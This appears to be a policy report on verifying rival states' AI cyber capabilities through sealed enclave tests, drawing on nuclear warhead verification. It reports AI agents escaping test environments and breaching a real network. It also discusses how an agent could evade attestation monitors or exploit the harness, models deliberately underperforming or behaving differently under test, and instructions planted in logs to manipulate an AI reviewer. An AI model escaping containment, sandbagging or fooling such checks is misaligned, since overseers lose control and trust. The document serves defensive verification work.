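AI agents escaped several test environments in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The Hugging Face incident in July was more sophisticated. According to Booz Allen, a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

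An enclave does little to prevent such escapes, because its purpose is to protect the program inside from the machine's operator. Trask and colleagues remove or restrict outgoing messages in the enclave's software, but a strong hacking model might find a flaw in that software. Secrecy adds to the danger because staff can't watch the agent's commands and stop it if it starts probing the wrong network, as they could in an ordinary test. A second model inside the enclave could watch for such behaviour instead.

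The most reliable protection is to disconnect the machines from the outside network. Both sides need a connection at first to check the attestations and load the weights and the range. They can then remove the outside cable and leave only the short link between the two servers. Inspectors would remove any wireless hardware beforehand. At the end, a small display could show the one-word answer to people from both sides, so the machines would never need to go back online.

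This is possible in a room that both states have inspected, but hardly possible in a commercial cloud, where the Gemini trial took place, because only software would separate the agent from other customers' computers. Relying on software was reasonable for the trial's small model, which only wrote replies, but it would be reckless for a model that the verifier suspects can break into hardened networks.

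AISI also kept internet access off during the Zero Energy test. An isolated agent can't download tools or look up manuals the way a real attacker would, so its score may be too low. The verifier can largely correct for this by storing a library of public tools and documentation in the range. The verifier should also use only made-up passwords and keys in the range, since exposed credentials were among the main causes of the summer's escapes.

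The link between the servers remains a possible route to the weights. An agent that controlled a machine in the range could make it return output designed to exploit a bug in the harness. The harness should therefore be short, accept only plain text of limited length, and run nothing it receives from the range.

### Whether attestation would catch a model that tampers

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models in cyber tests. If a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in), they write, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt at once. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe. The chip measures software only as it loads, so if an agent later changed the program in memory, a new attestation would still contain the same hashes. In the November attack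 on NEAR AI, for example, the attestation did not stop the malicious code.

Some measurement can continue during a run. Intel's TDX has registers that software can add to after start-up, and Linux can use them to record each new program file before running it. This would reveal an agent that installed a new program, but not one that altered a program already in memory. The weights are loaded as data after start-up, so the enclave checks them separately against the owner's commitment when they arrive. It would detect a later change only if it hashed them again.

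An attestation is also only a signed statement, so stopping the machine requires another program that keeps checking the hashes and can shut everything down. If that program runs on the same operating system as the harness, an agent that takes over the system can disable it or feed it the old hashes.

A separate guarantee processor would be a stronger monitor because the agent could not reach it, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware.

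A test in the near future would have to rely on simpler measures. If the range is on a separate server, the agent's commands never run on the same machine as its weights. The enclave can also make the harness read-only, hash it and the weights again after each run, and report "invalid" if either has changed. But an agent can cheat without changing either, for instance by finding the hidden string through a mistake in the range, in which case every hash would match but the score would be wrong.

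### Why the range is itself a secret

A range reveals what its builder knows about attacks and what it wants to defend. If the verifier copied the network of its own electricity grid, a model owner who saw the range would have a plan of the grid, with software versions and security settings. An invented company like the one in Zero Energy reveals much less, but a result on it is also weaker evidence of what the model could do to the grid.

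A range can also help an owner improve its model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of offensive cyber skill could help train that skill. A range especially suits reinforcement learning because a model can try thousands of attacks on it. An owner who obtained Zero Energy would get a training ground that took specialists five months to build. Records of successful attacks would also be useful training material.

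The owner could also train its model on the range just to pass the next test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws, but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. The gap suggests that fresh material can matter a lot, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the old flaws, because the new ones may have been harder. To avoid the problem, a verifier should still build a new range, because an owner could practise on any of SpecterOps's dozens of ready-made scenarios that it was able to rent.

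The sealed test protects the range only from the model's owner and the machine's operator. Outside firms that help build the range learn its contents, so the verifier has to trust them or build the range itself.

Secrecy also has a drawback for defenders. A model that does original research on a range may discover an unknown flaw in commercial software that real companies use. If the enclave deletes everything, nobody can fix the flaw. The two sides could agree in advance to send a description to the software's maker. But that would reveal part of the model's method, and a state that wanted to exploit the flaw would refuse.

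### From a range to a real network

Zero Energy tested whether a model could find a way through a network, but not whether it could avoid detection, keep its access or do serious damage while a security team fought back. Thesis9 adds that the range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. On a real network, for example, they could have tried to trick an employee into giving up a password.

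AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and tests on real software also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra still failed 62% of them, so a model that beats one hardened range every time can't necessarily break into every system.

Real intrusions are more direct evidence. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model could carry out a whole attack on a working network. Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous systems against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. But most of the summer's escapes relied on basic weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would perform against good defences.

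Attacks had not increased as much as these results might suggest. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks later. The model's public version also has safeguards, and only vetted users can get one with fewer restrictions. The lack of a matching rise is therefore weak evidence about what a state could do with an unrestricted model of its own.

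The verifier could make its range more realistic by adding a defender. A human defender would see the attacks, even in a sealed test, but a second AI model could watch the simulated network, lock accounts and disconnect machines instead. The verifier could also install the detection software it uses on its own networks and count a run as a success only if the agent reached its goal before an alarm went off. The answer would then depend partly on the quality of the defence, so a "no" might only mean that the defence was unusually good.

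A range without defenders is still useful, whether the model fails or succeeds. If a model can't take over a weakly defended network when nobody is watching, even with a large budget, it would probably fail against the same network with a security team. If it succeeds, the verifier knows that the model can find and exploit a route, and that stopping it may depend on how quickly defenders notice.

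## Which questions about a rival's cyber model can be answered

A "yes" from the sealed hacking test is much better evidence than a "no", and the same is true for most questions a government might ask about a rival's model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that this is because proving that something exists is generally easier than proving that it doesn't. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as a country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. To prove that it lacks the capability, the state would need convincing evidence about everything it could be hiding.

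### Why success counts for more than failure

Success in a sealed test proves ability because the model can't get outside help. If the owner ran the test on its own computers and sent back only the results, it could have human hackers do the work or pass the tasks to a stronger model. In the enclave, the model has only the agreed tools, and the owner committed to that model before the verifier sent the tasks. So if 30 of the 40 attacks work, the model in the enclave can carry out those 30.

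Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or the owner may have submitted an old version, trained the model to fail, or insisted on a budget it knew was too small. Harack and colleagues therefore treat every evaluation as a lower limit on ability, and point out that users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release, even when the developer is honest. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Taylor and colleagues found that expert testers could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from honest ones.

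How much a "no" should change the verifier's mind depends on what the owner wants. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner's best model could solve 20 of the tasks. An owner who wants to look harmless might hide such a model 80% of the time. The probability that the owner has one, given a "no", is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

so the test has barely moved the verifier from 50%. An owner who wants to look strong might hide its best model only 10% of the time, perhaps to keep it secret. In that case the same "no" lowers the probability to 9%. Failure is good evidence of weakness when the owner was trying to succeed.

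An owner that wants to deter a rival can therefore prove that its model is strong. Proving that a model is weak, to reassure a rival, is nearly impossible because a dishonest owner with a strong model gets the same "no" as an honest owner with a weak one.

How much the machine's security matters also depends on the owner's motive. An owner who wants a "no" can submit a weak model without breaking into the enclave, but one who wants a false "yes" would have to forge the result. The firm answers described below therefore depend on both sides trusting the machine, for example because they have inspected and sealed it together.

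### What 40 tasks can show

The simplest question is whether the model reaches a set level of capability, as in the hacking test. The verifier needs proof that the machine tested the committed model and followed the agreed scoring rule. The owner reveals one bit of information.

Even an honest score is partly luck, so the verifier also needs to know what success rates fit the result. If the model's chance of solving a task is *p*, and each result is independent of the others, it fails all 40 with probability (1 − *p*)^40. This equals 5% when

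*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

If a model fails all 40 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 7.2%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 40 less than 5% of the time.

For 30 successes, the lower bound is the rate at which a model would solve 30 or more tasks only 5% of the time. It is the value of *p* for which the sum, from *k* = 30 to 40, of

C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*)

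equals 0.05, where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 40. The solution is 0.613, so the model's true success rate is probably at least 61%. The same method gives bounds for the yes-or-no answer.

| What the verifier learns | 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| It solved none | at most 7.2% |
| "No", it solved fewer than 20 | at most 62% |
| "Yes", it solved at least 20 | at least 36% |
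| It solved exactly 30 | at least 61% |

The one-word answer protects the owner's secret but is quite imprecise. A model that usually solves well over half of such tasks could still get a "no" through bad luck.

An upper bound of 7.2% isn't very reassuring either. An attacker with that success rate who tried ten similar targets would get into at least one 53% of the time. The verifier would need 299 tasks without a success to bring the bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%.

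Both bounds assume that the results are independent. Suppose the 40 tasks are really eight groups of five near-copies, and the model solves either all or none of each group. The test then has only eight independent results. If the model fails every task, the upper bound is 31% instead of 7.2%. If it solves 30 tasks, or six of the eight groups, the lower bound is 40% instead of 61%. The bounds also apply only to the kind of task the verifier sampled, so 40 attacks on web servers reveal little about attacks on the controls of a power station.

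The lower bound depends on the seal and on fresh tasks. An owner who wanted to look strong could fill the committed file with ready-made attacks on known flaws. These attacks would endanger anyone who hadn't fixed the flaws, but they wouldn't show that the model can find new ones. The upper bound also requires that the owner submitted its best model and that the testers brought out its full ability. Without those assumptions, the 7.2% applies only to that model, that set-up and that kind of task.

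A verifier can also use secret tasks to spy on the model's owner. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier who tests whether a model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns about a weakness in the owner's military. In the hacking test, the verifier could make all 40 tasks copies of software that the owner's army uses. A "yes" would then show that the software is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues leave the problem open, but suggest letting neutral states examine the tasks, or replacing some of them with openly developed ones. If the result changed sharply after the replacement, the secret tasks were probably measuring something else.

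### Comparing two models

A verifier may care less about the absolute skill of the rival's model than about whether it is better than its own. Both models would run on the same tasks in the sealed machine, which would reveal only which one did better. This is a version of the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. If the verifier wrote all the tasks, it could train its own model on them first. Either a neutral state would have to write them, or each side could write half and accept that the other could train on the half it wrote.

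Forty tasks are too few to detect a moderate difference. Suppose the rival's model solves 30 and the verifier's solves 24, with 20 solved by both. The comparison then depends on the 14 tasks that only one model solved, ten by the rival's and four by the verifier's. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be a coin toss, and the rival's model would win ten or more by luck 9% of the time. With 160 tasks and the same proportions, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. The two sides should therefore agree on a minimum margin and allow the machine to report a draw.

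If the verifier entered its own best model and lost by a clear margin, it knows that the rival has a stronger one. If it won, the rival may still have a better model that it kept out of the test. The rival can reason in the same way about the verifier. Each side also knows or can estimate its own model's score, so the result reveals more than an ordinary threshold would. For example, a side that scored 24 and lost learns that the other scored at least 25.

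Asking only whether the model exceeds an agreed level of skill avoids that leak, but only a result above the level is reliable, because a lower one could reflect deliberate underperformance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that militaries might sometimes want to show that their systems are too weak to threaten others. It also calls designing tests that can withstand deliberate underperformance "a very difficult open problem", and adds that nobody is likely to list every worrying capability in advance.

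### Whether the tested model is still in use

A verifier who already has a test result may only want to know whether the owner still uses the same model. To check, the working machine recomputes the model's commitment and compares it with the earlier one. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle and one to four years from practical use. A match is firm evidence that that machine holds the same model, but a mismatch could mean anything from a corrected spelling mistake in the model's instructions to three months of further training. Each check reveals little, but frequent checks would show how often the owner updates its model.

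If the verifier can reach the model only through a remote connection, it can repeat the old test and compare scores. This would reveal a large change but couldn't confirm that the model is the same. Scores of 23 tasks one year and 26 the next could easily come from two different models, or from one model whose results varied by chance.

An owner that wants to reassure its rival can prove every month that a particular data centre still runs the model the verifier tested. But this proof is only as reassuring as the original test, and a "no" in that test was weak evidence.

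A verifier can also ask whether the model refuses dangerous requests in actual use. The test has to include the whole service, with its filters and instructions. The machine sends the verifier's requests, has a second model judge the replies, and reports whether any reply gave real help with an attack. If the model refused all of 3,000 requests, that would put its failure rate below 0.1% for requests of that kind.

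But real attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one unusual wording gets past the safeguards every time, a test that doesn't include it will miss the weakness, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. One harmful reply proves that the safeguards have a hole, but a test that finds none only makes large holes unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on reasoning models in which an internal signal of refusal fell sharply just before the reply. A tester who saw only the replies would not know how close the model had come to refusing or to helping.

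*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with testing a model through its public service. The tests would miss private uses of the model, such as a state's own cyberattacks. A dishonest owner might recognize the testers by their prompts or network addresses and give them a safer version. Testers also couldn't tell from a harmful answer whether the safeguards were weak or had been deliberately removed.

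The verifier would therefore need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and watching that data centre closely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes encrypting a new model so that it can run only on approved devices with the required safeguards. This could give a guarantee for a model that had never left such devices, but not for one whose weights the owner already has in unencrypted form, because no one can prove that the owner has deleted every copy.

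### A working exploit for a named program

An exploit is code or a series of inputs that takes advantage of a flaw. The owner can prove that it has an exploit for a given program by running the exploit in the sealed machine against a clean copy of the program and showing that it reaches a hidden string. The verifier needs proof that the copy is the publisher's real version with ordinary settings, which the publisher's hash can provide. Sometimes the owner can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require a trusted machine.

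A "yes" is about as firm as any answer about a secret can be, because the exploit either works or it doesn't, and the machine can run it ten times to rule out luck. If the owner presents no exploit, that doesn't prove the model can't produce one, since the owner can withhold one that works.

Naming the program helps the verifier find the flaw, as it does with a zero-knowledge proof. A country that tests one nuclear weapon still has the rest of its arsenal, but an owner who demonstrates an exploit may lose the use of it. The owner can limit the loss by demonstrating a flaw it is willing to give up, which may be enough to show that it has others like it.

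The verifier could also choose the program. It might send the software that controls its electricity grid into the sealed machine, give the owner's model a week to break it, and be the only one to receive the answer. If the model succeeded, the verifier would learn that its software is vulnerable, and the owner wouldn't learn which program was tested. The grid might still be unsafe if the model failed, because the owner may have bought an exploit or found one with another model.

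### Searching the usage logs

A government that has suffered a cyberattack may want to know whether a rival's model took part. Harack and colleagues note that victims generally can't identify a cyberattacker reliably, which makes the threat of punishment less credible. If the owner keeps a log of everything its model does, a search of that log could supply the missing evidence. The search might work like this:

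1. Each time the model receives a prompt or issues a command, the owner's system adds an entry to the log. Every entry contains the hash of the one before, and the owner publishes the latest hash each day, so it can't delete an old entry without changing all the later hashes.
2. The verifier sends the sealed machine an encrypted list of its network addresses and machine names, with the dates of the suspected attack.
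3. The machine checks the log against the published hashes and looks for entries that match the list.
4. A second AI model reads the matches and the entries around them, and judges whether they describe an attack.
5. The machine prints "yes" if it has found at least one attack and "no" if it hasn't.

Matching has to come before the AI review because even a very accurate reviewer raises too many false alarms on a large log. If a log has a billion entries and the reviewer wrongly reports an attack in one harmless entry out of a million, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the answer will be "yes" whether or not there was an attack. If only 5,000 entries match the list, the chance of even one false alarm is about 0.5%.

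But a narrow search is easy to evade. The owner's hackers could build a copy of the target network, let the model develop an attack on it, and then use the finished tool themselves, so the real addresses would never appear in the log. The reviewer could look for descriptions of the network instead, but then it would have to read far more entries. The owner could also plant instructions in the log for the reviewer to ignore what follows. Scher raises a similar concern about AI tools that check code for violations, which must resist manipulation and not sabotage the inspection themselves.

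The verifier could also abuse the search by listing a third country's networks to find out whom else the owner has attacked, or by adding the name of a suspected spy. To prevent this, the machine could accept only networks that the verifier proves it controls, for example with certificates like those websites use to prove their identity. The owner would then reveal one bit about its dealings with the verifier and nothing about anyone else.

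A "yes" is fairly firm evidence that the model acted against the network, because the owner has no reason to plant evidence against itself, but it doesn't show who was responsible. A criminal may have used a stolen account, or the verifier's own security staff may have hired a company to test their defences with the model. Comparing the times in the log with the times of the intrusion would help rule out some of these explanations.

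A "no" answer is reliable only if the log is complete. The chain of hashes prevents later deletions, but it doesn't ensure that the owner records every event. The recording devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose would largely solve this for a declared cluster, but they wouldn't detect a copy of the model on a server elsewhere.

A single attack needs very little hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's hardest range. If a similar model ran on eight chips, the attack would use about 123 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips over two months provide 2.9 million chip-hours, about 23,000 times as much. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small operation could hide within the margin of error of power sensors, and that too few people would know about it for whistleblowers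 or interviews to be reliable. They think only security features in the chips and recorders on the connections between chips might work for an operation that small.

A log search could therefore clear a commercial service of suspicion if the service keeps its records under outside supervision, but it could hardly clear an intelligence agency, which can run its own copy of the model without keeping a log.

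### Whether the owner has something stronger

An owner can leave its best model out of a test, so a claim that it has nothing stronger than the tested model is a claim about all of its computers. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four parts: confirming that the owner's declared activities happened as described, that those activities obey the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared large-scale uses, and that there are no hidden data centres.

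A cheater will choose whichever part of the verification is easiest to evade. If the verifier would detect a false description 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, it would catch a careful cheater only about 20% of the time. Extra checks help only if they strengthen the weakest part. Harack and colleagues give an example of two independent checks that a cheater could evade 20% and 5% of the time, and so would evade both only 1% of the time. For a small hacking project, however, the checks are unlikely to be independent. A loyal team of ten people with one server could escape satellites, power sensors and whistleblowers alike because it is small.

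The 2025 reports are fairly hopeful about larger projects. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't currently verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that the rules would have to cover small data centres and secret military uses. Baker and colleagues find plausible answers to every obstacle they identify and describe six largely separate kinds of check. However, they expect states to be able to evade the checks based on chips and sensors until much more research is done.

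Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) agree about known facilities, where inspectors can switch off the power if nothing else works, but are more pessimistic about hidden ones. They cite 1.12 million leading AI chips that researchers attribute to China but haven't traced to a company. Those chips would be enough for 140,000 eight-chip servers, any one of which could run a strong model. Most of the chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use, but the verifier can't tell which ones aren't.

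The reports also differ on whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider the programmes ready to use but of uncertain value, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Scher suggests financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Harack and colleagues think whistleblowers can help in open settings such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects. A state can choose loyal staff, keep the secret from everyone else and threaten the families of those who know. Harack and colleagues' view seems the most realistic for a hacking model inside an intelligence agency.

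Hardware could support a narrower claim. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, chips with the proposed guarantee processors could prove that nobody had ever used them to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing. This would be a rare firm negative answer, but it would cover only those chips, and it would show a limit on the computing used for training, not on the model's skill at hacking. The owner could still be using a stolen or published model.

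Verifiers have accepted imperfect answers before. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told senators considering a missile treaty in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification". He argued that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough. That reasoning is most convincing when a small violation does little harm, but a single hidden server with a strong hacking model could do a great deal of harm.

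### What the owner intends

A test of a model can't measure its owner's intentions. A model that finds flaws in power-station software could help an attacker, or help the station's engineers fix the flaws first. The closest check a machine could make is for a hidden instruction in the model, such as one to attack the verifier's networks if a war begins. Seth and Sankarapu think testing the model's behaviour is not enough for this and want evidence from inside the model as well. They cite detectors that read a model's internal activity and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. The sealed machine could run such detectors, but they concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question. Even if a model passed, its owner could give it a hostile order the next day.

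Governments usually judge each other's intentions by actions, especially those that involve a sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. The promise is convincing only if an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from an attack. If such a government expected to gain 100 from attacking and lose 30 in reputation, it would make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later.

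Powerful AI makes such promises less credible for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a loss that seems large to a state today may seem trivial once it has become far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not bind the next government. A stronger measure is a foreclosure guarantee, their term for an action that would make an attack very difficult or impossible. This is hard to arrange for a hacking model because the owner can't prove that it has destroyed every copy.

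Asking officials directly might help a little, and Scher proposes research into better lie detection. The CIA and the NSA already require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. An official may also answer honestly about a policy that the government later changes.

Despite these problems, Patell and Guest see some hope, because a rival doesn't need certainty. It may already doubt that a decisive attack is possible, or that the owner wants to launch one, and a little more reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. A sealed system can help by checking specific promises. If the owner has promised to keep a particular model in one data centre with its safeguards on, monthly proofs can show that it is keeping that promise in the places the verifier can check.

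| Question | What the verifier needs proof of | What leaks besides the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do at least this much? | the committed model, fresh tasks, correct scoring | little, unless the tasks target the owner's own systems | "yes" is firm; "no" is weak |
| Is it stronger than ours, or above an agreed level? | the same for each model tested | a comparison reveals something about both scores | "stronger" is firm with enough tasks; "weaker" is not |
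| Is it the model that was tested before? | a matching commitment on the working machine | how often the owner updates it | a match is firm for that machine; a mismatch may be trivial |
| Does it refuse certain requests in use? | the whole service, and every running copy | little in a sealed test; the verifier's concerns in an open one | a harmful reply proves a hole; refusals say little about private copies |
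| Does the owner have a working exploit for this program? | a genuine copy of the program | the program's name, which may lead others to the flaw | "yes" is very firm; nobody can prove "no" |
| Did the owner use it against a listed network? | a complete log, and control of the listed networks | little, if the verifier can list only its own networks | "yes" is fairly firm, but not about who ordered it; "no" is only as good as the log |
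| Does the owner have nothing stronger? | an account of all its chips and models | the location and use of its computers | no firm answer; checks can limit large projects but not small ones |
| What does the owner intend? | nothing a machine can compute | – | no answer; checks can only show whether the owner is keeping specific promises |

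## Whether rival states would agree to answer

Rival states could build a good machine for the hacking test and still refuse to use it. The closest precedent is nuclear disarmament, where an inspector wants to know whether an object is a genuine warhead, but the country that owns it (the host) won't reveal the design.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

The traditional solution is an information barrier, an instrument that measures a warhead's radiation, analyses the data internally, and shows only a green or red light. An enclave that runs 40 hacking tasks and prints one word is essentially the same device. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why such instruments are hard to trust. The host has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody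 tampered with it while it was in the host's building. Complex electronics make both checks harder. The researchers therefore looked for a method that never records the secret.

The version they published in 2014 uses bubble detectors, in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. Suppose one detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in front of it, but only 300 behind a genuine warhead, which blocks the other neutrons. The 300 is secret, because many such counts together form a picture of the design. The inspection then works like this:

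1. The two sides obtain a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine.
2. In private, the host preloads the detectors with the complement of the expected count, here 700 bubbles. It prepares one set for the reference warhead and an identical set for the object under test.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object.
4. A neutron source shines through both objects for an agreed time, which adds about 300 bubbles behind each genuine warhead.
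5. Both sides count the bubbles. Every detector shows about 1,000, whatever the shape of the warhead, so the inspector sees a flat picture and learns nothing about the design.

The counts vary randomly by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), but this variation is the same size at every detector, so it reveals nothing either. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through instead of 300, its detector shows 1,150, which is far too high to be chance.

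The host could try to hide the fake by preloading its detector with 550. But if the inspector happens to swap the sets, the reference warhead shows 850 and the fake 1,150. A cheating host therefore has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3% chance over five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after the fifth round. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because an uneven picture contains information about the objects.

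A later experiment tested the idea with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. The matching arrangement gave a flat result. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes, made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube, or removing one. A fourth fake, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was less obvious, because a genuine object would give a result that uneven about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

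China has worked on the problem too. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) simulated an inspection in which a neural network recognizes genuine warheads without a reference to compare them with. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists jointly proposed more than a decade ago.

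No treaty has used a zero-knowledge inspection. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, was the first to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains. Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their strategic weapons, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

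A simpler device helped to produce the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. This was structured transparency, though not under that name, and it answered a question about a physical object passing through a known gate.

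### Why a model is harder to check

The warhead protocol shows whether two objects are the same. A cryptographic commitment does this for models in moments. It is harder to establish things about models that a nuclear inspector can largely take for granted about warheads.

To verify warheads, inspectors need one they know is genuine to compare the others against. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes how a joint team could get one by arriving unannounced at a missile base and picking a weapon at random. The weapon is almost certainly real, because a country is unlikely to rely on missiles with fake warheads. To do the same with a hacking model, inspectors would have to enter an intelligence agency unannounced and copy whatever model its hackers were using. Even if an agency allowed this, its staff could swap the file before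 the inspectors reached the computer.

Software is also easy to copy, so deleting a model, unlike dismantling a warhead, achieves nothing if another copy exists. A developer can also change a model every week, while a warhead design can stay the same for decades. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University favours technical verification but concedes that arms control offers only limited guidance for this reason. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), she points out that models are opaque, change rapidly, and may behave differently when they recognize a test. She therefore wants continuous checks instead of a one-off certificate.

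An inspector can also authenticate a warhead without setting it off, but the only way to find out whether a model can hack is to run it. The machine running the hacking test has to process the secret weights, so the test needs an information barrier, unlike the bubble detectors used on warheads.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons, some $2.7 trillion in 2016, when agreed limits could leave both sides better off. They argue that states refuse to let inspectors go everywhere because of what else the inspectors would see. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating by the other, doesn't account for this refusal, since full access could remove that fear. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the military advantage it gains than keep the agreement.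 States can't reach a deal if no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Their condition for deterring cheating, leaving out the lower value that states place on the future, is

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal to both parties together, G is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

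In an invented example, S is 12, G is 100 and *k* is 2. If λ is 10%, monitoring must catch the cheater at least 63% of the time. If λ rises to 12%, it must do so at least 81% of the time. Faster arming therefore requires closer inspection. This makes AI models used for hacking hard to limit, because an owner can improve one in a few hours on a single chip. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

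How much monitoring a state will accept depends on what other secrets the monitoring could expose. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could count the ships. Britain refused inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to sites linked to this office even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide. A state that refuses the hacking test may likewise be protecting its model's weights or other secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous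 the model is.

The sealed test eases this conflict for one submitted model, because the verifier learns only a yes or no. But verifying a treaty that banned strong hacking models would also require showing that the owner had no stronger model. That would mean checking the computers of intelligence agencies, which hold a state's other secrets, so almost all of the conflict would return. States therefore seem much more likely to agree to a test of one model than to a verified ban.

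### When a state gains by revealing a secret

An owner who wants to deter a rival has a different problem, which Green and Long (2017) describe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but if the owner only claims to have it, the rival may not believe them, and if the owner demonstrates it, the rival may find a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that when deciding whether to reveal a capability, states should consider how easily they could replace it and how well the rival could respond.

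| | The rival could respond quickly | The rival would respond slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | conceal | depends on the case |
| The state has substitutes | depends on the case | reveal |

An alleged American programme called CANOPY WING, meant to disrupt Soviet military command systems, belongs in the top left. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have easily fixed the weaknesses it exploited. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet air defence force's communications would have been slow and expensive.

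A state may hide a capability at one time and reveal it at another. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the United States could track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. After a spy revealed it, the Soviets began to keep their submarines close to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of this ability and spoke about it openly, because it believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew.

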